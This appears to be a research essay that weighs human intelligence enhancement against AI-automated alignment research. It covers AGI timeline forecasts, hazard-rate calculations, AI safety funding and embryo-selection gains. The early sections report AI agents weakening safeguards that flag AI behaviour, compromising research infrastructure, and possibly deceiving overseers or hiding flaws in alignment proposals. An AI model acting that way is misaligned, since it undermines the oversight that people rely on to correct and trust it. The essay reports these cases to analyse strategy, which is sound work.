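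Bowkis and colleagues think an AI's mistakes will also be harder to spot than a person's. Training rewards the model for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones judges tend to miss. Some will be errors that no human would make and few reviewers would look for. An agent might, for example, name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under examination that it is being tested. Agents could make such mistakes without bad intentions. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments and better theories corrected them, but people might discover an error about a superintelligence only after releasing it.

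Yudkowsky and Soares do expect an AI able to solve alignment to have bad intentions. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that such an AI would already be dangerous because it would understand minds well enough to deceive the people relying on it. Catching it in a lie wouldn't make it honest. Developers could keep asking for new proposals until one had no visible flaws, but this would only select for flaws they couldn't see.

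The first part of that argument looks weaker after the mathematics results. Models have solved problems that defeated the best human mathematicians for decades, and they haven't taken over the world. An AI might likewise contribute a great deal to alignment before it could overpower anyone. But understanding minds has more in common with deceiving them than understanding fluids does. Current models are also not harmless. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused some training for two weeks. In October, EconoTimes reports, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

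Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that frontier models are also becoming harder for humans to oversee. OpenAI admits that it can't assume safety research will keep pace with its models' abilities. Its chief scientist has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

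### Is checking easier than inventing?

Supporters of automated research can reply that people often recognise a good answer they could not have found themselves. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the answer. Perhaps researchers of ordinary ability could judge an alignment proposal that only a superhuman mind could have written, especially if other AIs looked for mistakes in it and broke long arguments into short ones.

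This probably works for many parts of a proposal, but it is less convincing for the final judgement that a system is safe, because failing to find a flaw in a plan doesn't show that the plan is good. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways of getting agents to do fuzzy tasks reliably. One is to train them on tasks that people can grade and hope that they also do well on tasks that people can't. The other is scalable oversight, which uses AI help or smaller subtasks to give people a better basis for grading. Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight methods may fail because none has a good way of combining pieces of evidence that share errors. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that researchers can't reliably judge even one another's plans, researchers will find an AI's plans harder still to judge.

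The objection also applies to enhanced people, though their advocates tend not to mention this. If someone with an IQ of 205 proposed a way of aligning a superintelligence, governments and companies run by ordinary people would still have to decide whether to believe it. If enhanced people are as "pre-aligned" as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, sabotage is less of a worry, but they could still make an honest mistake that only another genius could find. There would need to be enough enhanced researchers to check one another's work, and they would have to think independently enough not to all make the same mistake.

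### Do current systems only borrow human insight?

Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI is as close to replacing human thinkers as it looks. He distinguishes fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills built up by past thinking. He argues that current AIs are good at roughly the things for which plenty of human examples exist, and that they got most of their ability by copying what human fluid intelligence had already produced, with some help from further training and from fast, cheap computers. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because that research isn't held back by a shortage of code. On this view, AI will be least useful in alignment, where no human has found an answer for it to copy.

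Some of the evidence fits. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Novaknown reports that 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes how Claude met a challenge in theoretical physics within about a month. This success doesn't help much to settle the question, because von Hippel deliberately chose a calculation that researchers knew how to do in principle but that seemed too big to carry out, so it tested stamina more than originality.

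The Navier–Stokes result is harder to classify because people dispute where the idea came from. Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a human plan very quickly, as Benson-Tilsen would predict. Buckmaster and Alpöge have since proved that the fluid's speed can become infinite even without an outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. But they relied heavily on AI, so the human and machine contributions to that proof are hard to separate too.

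The invariant subspace result is the best evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view. Claude built on tools that human mathematicians had developed, as every mathematician does, and no one had a solution for it to copy. The strong version of his claim, that these systems can't find important ideas people haven't already had, no longer seems tenable. A weaker version still holds, because in each of the 2026 results people supplied a precise question and a reliable way of recognising the answer. Alignment has neither, and the results are little evidence that AI can work out what the right question is.

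### What is left for enhanced people to do?

Automated alignment research could succeed, fail noticeably, or fail without anyone noticing. If it succeeds, enhancement adds little to safety. If it fails unnoticed, a company may release a misaligned superintelligence, and enhanced people will come too late to help. Enhancement matters most if the failure is obvious and everyone stops to look for another way.

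A donor might give research by AI systems a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, a 30 per cent chance of failing in a way people notice, and a 30 per cent chance of failing unnoticed. Enhancement would then help only if people noticed the failure, which is at most 30 per cent of cases. Better methods of checking AI research could raise the chance of noticed failure to 40 per cent and lower the chance of unnoticed failure to 20 per cent. That would make enhancement a third more valuable and also prevent some disasters directly. Someone who believes in enhancement therefore has a reason to fund better checking first.

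AI progress also changes which abilities are worth enhancing. Before 2026, another mathematician of von Neumann's ability might have been valuable for proving theorems, which AI now does cheaply. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities and decide which results to believe, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what its agents write. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for agents' poor research taste, but expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck as a result. Enhanced people would therefore be most useful as judges of AI research. This weakens the case for programmes aimed only at IQ, because IQ may be a poor guide to judgement.

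On its supplement page about making humans smarter, If Anyone Builds It suggests that AI built specifically for biotechnology could also speed up enhancement. Such AI can't make a child grow up faster, but the prospect of it affects which enhancement grants to make now. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt advise postponing work that AI will soon do cheaply. For enhancement, that means putting off data analysis that a model may do next year and starting first on long animal studies and safety trials, which will take years however capable AI becomes.

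## Could enhanced people arrive in time to matter?

### How long each route takes

Nobody can yet make an embryo with the genes of a genius, and a child born from one would need about 20 years before they could do research. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* treats the genetics as good enough already and the epigenome, the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses, as the main obstacle. A sperm, egg or early embryo needs the right marks for a child to develop normally, and biologists don't fully understand what those marks are or how to give them to a cell grown in a laboratory. If they solved this by 2036, the first children would turn 20 in about 2057.

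Even that date holds only if nobody waits to see how the first children turn out. Benson-Tilsen thinks waiting is probably unnecessary, because billions of living people already show what the genes do and researchers can test most of the cell biology in animals. Parents and regulators may still want to see some of the children reach age ten in good health first. In that case, large numbers of enhanced researchers would not start work until the late 2060s.

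Enhancing adults avoids the wait for enhanced children to grow up, and it could start with people who are already good at alignment research. Benson-Tilsen says he would work on it himself if he thought it could produce large gains within a couple of decades, and that he would probably join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he doubts that adult enhancement would be faster, because there is no strong reason to think any existing method would work.

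Brain gene editing has to get editing molecules into enormous numbers of cells without damaging their DNA. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood, so he estimates that editing could add at most two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points), and calls that optimistic. Brain implants have fewer than 10,000 connections today, and he thinks a large effect would probably take more than a million. Each tenfold increase could take years of research. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

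Testing is slow too. Geneticists can compare the genes and test scores of huge numbers of people, but researchers testing an implant might wait a year for a single data point, and any improvement might come only from practice at the test. Animal experiments are little help because nobody has a good measure of animal intelligence that carries over to humans. Researchers would have to run many experiments one after another. If a method for adults took ten rounds of three years each (invented figures), developing it would take longer than a child takes to grow up.

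This is a reasonable argument against expecting quick results from adult enhancement, but part of it assumes limited funding. A programme with enough money could run many experiments at once, which is why Benson-Tilsen makes an exception for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### What a few years are worth

His case for working on enhancement despite the delay uses a hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before. Suppose enhanced people would make the world safe 50 years from now, and extra funding gets them there in 40. The funding then prevents any catastrophe that AGI would have caused between year 40 and year 50. If the hazard rate is h, the chance that AGI arrives in those ten years is

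(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

The first term is the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by year 40, and the second is the chance that it hasn't arrived by year 50. At a hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, the speed-up averts 5.2 percentage points of risk. At 10 per cent it averts 1.0 point, and at 20 per cent only 0.01, because AGI will almost certainly have arrived long before the enhanced people are ready. The benefit peaks at 8.2 points when (1 − h)^10 equals 0.8, a hazard rate of about 2.2 per cent. At lower rates it shrinks because there is less risk to avert in those ten years, and at 1 per cent it is 6.4 points.

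Benson-Tilsen works through a more detailed version in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022). The model assumes that enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment for 20 years after the technology works. They then have to complete ten stages of research in order, each taking two years on average. At a hazard rate of 5 per cent, getting the technology in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and getting it in 10 years instead of 15 lowers it by 1.8. At 3 per cent, getting it in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the risk by 3.1 points.

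In this version, the solution comes on average 40 years after the technology. If the technology already worked today, enhanced people would therefore finish around year 40 of the simpler example, so that example is generous to enhancement.

The detailed version also shows how much waiting for children to grow up lowers the chance of finishing before AGI arrives. If germline enhancement worked today and the hazard rate were 5 per cent, enhanced people would have about a 14 per cent chance of finishing in time. If adults could be enhanced today, the chance would be 38 per cent. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent, the chances fall to 2 per cent for germline enhancement and 15 per cent for adult enhancement. Donors who expect AGI soon but still want to fund enhancement therefore have reason to favour adult methods, even ones that are several times less likely to work.

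Benson-Tilsen openly makes two assumptions that inflate all these figures. He assumes that enhanced people are certain to save the world once they finish, and that AGI is certain to destroy it if it arrives before then. Suppose instead that enhanced people have a 30 per cent chance of success, and that AGI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives and otherwise ends the danger. The 5.2 points at a 5 per cent hazard rate then shrink to about 0.8. He also treats the arrival of AGI as unaffected by enhancement, although he thinks enhancement could delay AGI by weakening the motive to build it, or bring it forward by making AI developers hurry. He admits that some people will doubt whether anyone could bring such a plan forward by five or ten years.

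### When forecasters expect AGI

In 2022, Benson-Tilsen called a 5 per cent annual chance of AGI arriving "pretty aggressive". More recently he called 10 per cent extremely aggressive. At that rate, AGI has an even chance of arriving in under seven years, which is now an ordinary view among people who work on AI safety. In February 2026, the median leader in one survey of the field gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

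Some forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that during 2027 a company will be able to replace its human researchers with AI and do better than the best human team, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November below 4 per cent. Such a large surprise is a reason to take the news seriously but also to be cautious about the new forecast.

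The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed position that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

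Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will cause an explosion in its own abilities within three years just by making better use of the computers and data it already has. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *Q3.5* forecast, puts the chance of an early explosion above 50 per cent.

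Benson-Tilsen expects AGI much later than any of them. In his earlier essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave a median of about 2075 and said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would require. Mother Jones reported in April 2026 that he put the chance of AGI by 2050 at around 20 per cent, which is close to what the essay implied. He gave both figures before the autumn's AI results in mathematics.

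Benson-Tilsen defends late dates for advanced AI in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski, who put about a 50 per cent chance on rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Benson-Tilsen argues that a very strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search and people mostly haven't found yet. Demski answers that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like. He adds that AI only has to become good enough at AI research to help remove its remaining weaknesses.

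Events since then have favored Demski's view. He and Benson-Tilsen agreed at the time that AI did badly on new problems, and Demski said a model asked to prove a new theorem would typically make a basic logical mistake. By December 2026 a model had settled the invariant subspace problem. But Demski admitted that his forecasts depended heavily on whom he had spoken to last. After talking to Benson-Tilsen he expected superintelligence to take decades, and after talking to Kokotajlo he expected it in less than ten years.

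The next table turns three of these forecasts into constant hazard rates, counting from 2026, and applies the simple formula to them.

| Forecast | Hazard rate per year | Chance that AGI has not come by year 40 | Risk averted by moving safety from year 50 to year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders: 50% by 2033 | 9.4% | 2% | 1.2 points |
| Erdil: 50% by 2040 | 4.8% | 14% | 5.4 points |
| Benson-Tilsen: 20% by 2050 | 0.9% | 69% | 6.1 points |

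The rows aren't fully comparable. Benson-Tilsen's 20 per cent figure is for AGI turning against humanity, so it needs no further discount for the chance that AGI turns out well. Erdil's date is for full automation. He and Kokotajlo also disagree about how well powerful AIs would treat people. Under Lifland and colleagues' forecast, the benefit would be negligible if the hazard rate were constant.

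### What if AI stalls?

A constant hazard rate poorly describes what many people who expect AGI early believe. A donor might give AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving within ten years. At a constant rate, this is about 15 per cent a year, and the speed-up from year 50 to year 40 averts only 0.13 percentage points of risk. But the donor may also think that if AGI hasn't arrived in ten years, today's methods have probably stalled and the hazard rate will drop to 2 per cent a year. The same speed-up then averts 2.0 percentage points, about 15 times as much.

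So whether enhancement is worth funding depends both on when someone thinks AGI will probably arrive and on how much longer they think it would take if it didn't arrive by then. In January 2026 Kokotajlo, who is known for early forecasts, gave a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would come after 2195. If such a long delay is that likely, enhanced people have a real chance of arriving in time.

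Toby Ord argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that when the plausible dates for AGI cover a wide range, people should work on a balanced mix of projects, though he agreed that work for early dates has special advantages. But definitions of a late date vary. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, "long timelines" means that AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2045, when a child born in 2037 would be eight. Preparing for AGI in the 2040s is sensible, but germline enhancement only makes sense as a plan for the 2060s or later.

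### How a pause changes the sum

A pause could also delay AGI until then. Only the years in which someone might build AGI count in the formula. Suppose the hazard rate is 10 per cent a year, but a 30-year pause begins soon and reduces the rate to zero while it lasts. By year 40 the world has been exposed for 10 years instead of 40, and by year 50 for 20 instead of 50. Bringing safety forward from year 50 to year 40 then averts 0.9^10 − 0.9^20, or about 23 percentage points of risk, compared with 1 point without a pause.

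Even if such a pause has only a one in ten chance, the average benefit is about 3.1 points, and nearly three quarters of it comes from cases with a pause. For someone who expects AGI early, paying for enhancement is mostly a bet that governments will stop AI for decades. The figures assume that the danger returns at its old level when the pause ends. If companies kept improving their computers during the pause, AGI might follow quickly, and enhanced people would have to finish their work before the pause ended.

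Most proposed slowdowns are much shorter. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but doesn't predict, that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its co-author Thomas Larsen described the aim in Axios' *First look* (2026) as spreading the change over "maybe a decade or so". At a 10 per cent hazard rate, a ten-year pause would make the speed-up almost three times as valuable, but it would end before a child conceived on the day of the agreement had finished school. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, which also needn't take decades.

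*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes an agreement that suits enhancement much better. It would halt dangerous AI advances until development can go ahead without risks such as human extinction. Because the ban would have no fixed end, it could last long enough for enhanced children to grow up and do research, if governments kept it in force.

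Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that faster biology would not remove the need for a shutdown. Even if AI-assisted medicine produced people smarter than Einstein early, those people probably couldn't solve alignment and then build a safe superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race. Benson-Tilsen's figures support this. Even if adults were enhanced today, a 10 per cent hazard rate would give an 85 per cent chance that AGI arrives before the ten stages of research are finished.

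Benson-Tilsen, who also puts a pause first, compares a pause without progress on a lasting solution to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. He says that if enhanced people are the only way out, getting them a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. The formula gives the same result, because either change removes one year of exposure. But if there are other ways out, the extra year of pause is worth more, because it also gives ordinary alignment researchers and treaty negotiators another year, while a year's progress in stem-cell biology doesn't help them.

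Some people would reject a pause this long even if it were possible. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause at all. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Most adults alive today would die during a 40-year wait for enhanced researchers, so the plan does badly by that standard, though it looks better to someone who gives equal weight to future generations.

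If Erdil's or Benson-Tilsen's AI timelines are right, enhanced people could arrive in time often enough to justify funding enhancement even without a pause in AI development. The case mostly fails on the safety leaders' timelines, and on those of Lifland and colleagues it requires either a stall in AI progress or a pause lasting decades. Donors who accept these earlier timelines should therefore give the campaign for a pause much higher priority than enhancement. They might still pay for a few slow experiments now, since a laboratory that waited for a treaty in 2030 would lose four years.

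## What does a further dollar of alignment or governance spending buy?

Donors roughly tripled their spending on direct AI safety work in 2026. The figures for each funder in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some grants appear twice because funders sometimes give through one another, but the growth is too large for double counting to explain. Several of the 2026 figures are also guesses. For example, the $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first.

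More than half of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

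Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in grants from him for that round, of which about $9.7 million depends on other donors matching it. By one outside count, about $29 million of the total went to AI and $2.6 million to pandemic protection. The rest went to causes such as forecasting and longevity.

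### The money still to come

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, could outspend all of them. It held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away only about $41 million in 2025. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

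Only part of this money pays for direct AI safety work. The foundation also funds research on diseases and on the future of jobs. In June it was completing more than $130 million in grants for what Zaremba calls "AI resilience" in *Resilience in the age of AI*. That programme covers the safety of AI models, but also engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people.

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 may produce even more. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, about $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

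Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). If 5 per cent of that went to direct AI safety work, it would be $2 billion a year, more than the 2026 total. But charities working on poverty and animal welfare are hoping for the same money.

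The money could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI too. One commenter suggested that the loss might not matter much, since safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. But it would matter a great deal for enhancement, because a stall is one of the few situations in which enhanced people would have time to help. Donors who plan to fund enhancement in case AI stalls therefore have reason not to keep that money in AI shares.

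### How many people do the work

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people were working full time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Among government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute has 75 people across the two lists, the European AI Office 50 and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation 10.

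These numbers could be wrong by a lot. The author used a search engine and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated each one's staff from its website. One commenter pointed out that the count misses the many academics who work on safety at places that don't call themselves safety organisations. Another, who works at a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 people, said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI. Apart Research is on the technical list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

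The field is very small by the standards of the AI industry, even if the headcount estimate is far off. It is also growing more slowly than its funding. Headcount rose by about 40 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. If that rate continued, the field had about 1,550 people in 2026, and philanthropic money per person rose from around $500,000 to nearly $1.2 million. Companies and governments pay many of these people, so the sum available for each person who depends on donations is even higher.

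Governments also fund outside research. The UK AI Security Institute oversees the Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million from public and private backers and funded 60 projects in its first round, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK alignment project*.

### When money outgrows the people who can use it

Returns diminish as funders use up the best opportunities, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund accounts for this in its decisions. Its evaluators estimate a marginal utility function for every applicant, which describes how much good each successive dollar would do. An evaluator might think that a group's first $200,000 would pay for an excellent founder and its next $200,000 for an assistant who adds half as much value. The evaluator would then weigh that second $200,000 against the first $200,000 for another applicant.

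A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good. Going from $900 million to $1.8 billion then achieves as much as going from $450 million to $900 million did, but costs twice as much. Under this rule, the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the budget, so growth from $550 million to $1.8 billion in a single year would have cut that value by about 70 per cent.

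The rule may be too pessimistic for AI safety. A project that was premature in 2023 may be urgent now that AI agents break into real computer systems, and funders can use AI to do some kinds of research without hiring anyone. Coefficient Giving also argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand.

But funders say they are short of people more than money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own impact. In early 2026 a former grantmaker there estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated and recommended AI safety grants full time. With $1.8 billion to give away, each would be responsible for $30 million to $60 million a year. The same person had regularly seen proposals rejected or left waiting because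 nobody had time to study them, though the proposals were probably good enough to fund.

Suppose a policy group needs $500,000 that Coefficient Giving would have provided. If a donor pays instead, the foundation can spend that sum on its next-best grant, so the donor's counterfactual impact is whatever that grant achieves. If the foundation has no staff free to find such a grant, the money may sit unused for a year or more. A donor who can judge proposals achieves much more by funding good ones that the foundation hasn't had time to read.

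Large funders are trying to remove the bottleneck. Coefficient Giving now usually requires only one person besides a grant's investigator to approve the grant. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it agreed to give him $10 million for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also makes much bigger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Quick decisions and big grants save staff time, but they make it easier to fund something mediocre, and nobody will know for some years whether that has happened.

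### What typical projects cost

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants give an idea of what alignment and governance work costs. The fund recommended $202,000 to $258,000 each for research led by James Payor, David Lorell and John Wentworth, roughly the yearly cost of an experienced independent researcher, including overheads. Grants to policy organisations varied widely; SaferAI received $311,000 and the AI Policy Institute $1.6 million. Such organisations often have other donors, so these grants don't show what one costs to run.

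Training looks much cheaper. Longterm Wiki, a weak source, puts the cost of moving one person into an AI safety career at $5,000 to $40,000, depending on how much mentoring the programme provides. Some of those people would have made the move anyway. If only a third needed the programme, the cost per extra person is three times as high. Fellowships that pay a living wage cost more. Anthropic's pays $2,100 a week, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, or about $55,000 for six months, excluding mentors and computing power.

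| Type of spending | Approximate price | What $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced independent researcher | $202,000–258,000 a year | 4 or 5 researchers for a year |
| Fellowship stipend | $55,000 for six months | 18 fellows |
| Career change through a training programme | $5,000–40,000 | 25 to 200 people |
| Grant to a policy organisation (two examples) | $311,000 for SaferAI, $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute | 3 grants of the smaller size, or about 60 per cent of the larger one |
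| Redwood Research's expansion | about $35 million a year | 10 days |

The last row shows where much of the new money goes. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, had ten people in the 2025 headcount. Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended more than $70 million for it over two years, which can't all be for ordinary salaries. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to budget for more computing power and for pay that can compete with AI companies. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a similar expansion at another research group, which had about 15 people in the same headcount.

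The cheapest item in the table may not be the best buy. Because supervisors are so scarce, another 200 career changes might contribute less than five experienced researchers would.

### What a cut in existential risk costs

None of these prices measures how much safer anyone becomes. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy organisation, published a model that partly addressed this gap. The model estimated how many extra years of research various field-building programmes would produce, including several of the Center's own, and adjusted each year for the researcher's ability, the relevance of the topic and the delay before the work began. It estimated that cheap events at machine-learning conferences were more than a hundred times as cost-effective as some student programmes, because they could reach many established researchers at once.

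That result depends on a guess about how many researchers change direction after attending an event, and for how long. The model also measures research, so a donor concerned with existential risk has to guess how much a year of research reduces it. Since the field had far less money in 2023, the results are poor evidence of what another dollar would buy now.

In 2021 Linch Zhang asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much donors should pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Zhang was comfortable with $100 million if the estimate of the benefit was robust, and leaned against paying $1 billion without more research. These figures reflect what the reduction might be worth to donors, and don't show that anyone can deliver it.

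A rough calculation makes even the higher price look reasonable. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, lowering its probability by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives on average. That works out to $125 per life at a price of $100 million, and $1,250 at $1 billion. The best global health charities need several thousand dollars to save a life. Donors with more money run out of cheaper opportunities, so they should accept higher prices. The thresholds of 2021 are therefore probably too low for donors who have just become rich from AI shares.

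What the next dollar actually achieves is much harder to pin down. Take the rule that every doubling of the budget does equal good, and let d be the number of percentage points by which doubling a year's spending lowers existential risk. With annual spending of S, the price of a further 0.01 points is approximately

0.01 × S × ln 2 ÷ d

where ln 2 is about 0.69. At $1.8 billion a year, the price is $25 million if a doubling lowers risk by half a point, $250 million if it lowers risk by 0.05 points, and $2.5 billion if it lowers risk by 0.005 points. The first would be a bargain and the last would fail both of Zhang's thresholds. Sensible people could hold any of the three views, because nobody has measured d and nobody has a good way to do so. At the 2025 level of spending, each price would have been less than a third as high.

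Political giving requires even more guesses. If $1 million raised a candidate's chance of winning by 1 percentage point, the candidate's victory raised the chance of a strong AI safety law by 1 point, and the law lowered existential risk by 1 point, then the $1 million would lower existential risk by 0.0001 points. At that rate, a 0.01-point reduction would cost $100 million. If each of the three guesses is three times too optimistic, that reduction would cost $2.7 billion.

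Small donors have an advantage in political giving. American law bars charitable foundations from supporting candidates and limits an individual's gift to a federal candidate to a few thousand dollars per election. A large foundation therefore can't replace such a gift, as it could a grant to a research group. Rich individuals can still spend unlimited sums on independent campaigning, which reduces the advantage, but the restrictions make it more plausible that a small donor's gift has counterfactual impact.

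### Where leaders in the field would put more

The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees that February, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent. Among the 48 who answered a second question, the median respondent gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033.

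The surveyed leaders put advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States at the top when asked which areas of work most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14 options. The written results don't mention enhancement, so the survey provides little evidence of how these leaders would rank it. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI and would have given it much more.

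Respondents also rated broad types of risk from −2 (much less money and effort) to +2 (much more). Work on people using AI to seize power scored highest, at +0.78. Misaligned AI taking over, which enhancement is mainly meant to address, scored −0.14. Most of the opposition came from people who expected AGI after 2032. Their forecasts leave the most time for enhancement, so its advocates can't assume that everyone who expects AGI late is looking for new ways to solve alignment.

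These answers aren't a fair sample of expert opinion. Critics said the organisers had invited mostly people from one school of thought, and several widely read memos at the meeting had argued for more work on human takeover. The organisers replied that many attendees probably answered before reading the memos. The wording was also ambiguous, so some people may have been dividing a fixed budget while others were voting for everything to grow.

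The low ranking of technical research is still informative, because it comes from people who have often spent their careers supporting such research. It also fits the signs that established technical groups now have plenty of money. An enhancement grant probably has to beat a grant to a good advocacy group that the large foundations have overlooked, which is harder than beating another grant to a well-funded laboratory.

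## What do cost-effectiveness estimates for enhancement show?

An enhancement grant is better than a grant to an overlooked advocacy group only if it removes more existential risk per dollar. Most published estimates instead measure how many IQ points parents can gain for a child by choosing among embryos, and what those points are worth in earnings. These estimates matter here mainly because companies now advertise large IQ gains, which a donor could mistake for progress towards producing people who can solve alignment.

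### How many points embryo selection adds

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated the most that choosing among a couple's embryos could raise a child's IQ. They assumed that an ideal polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, would explain half of the differences in people's IQ. Embryos from one couple differ less than unrelated people do, so their predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom simulated 10 million couples who each chose the embryo with the highest prediction. The average gain was 4.2 IQ points with two embryos, 11.5 with ten, 18.8 with 100 and 24.3 with 1,000 (results reproduced in Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*).

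The gains grow slowly because extreme values are rare on a bell curve. A short formula gives almost the same numbers:

average gain = 15 × √(R ÷ 2) × m

R is the share of people's IQ differences that the score explains through the child's own genes, leaving out family background. The formula halves R because siblings are genetically similar. m is how many standard deviations the best embryo lies above its group's average, which is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for 1,000.

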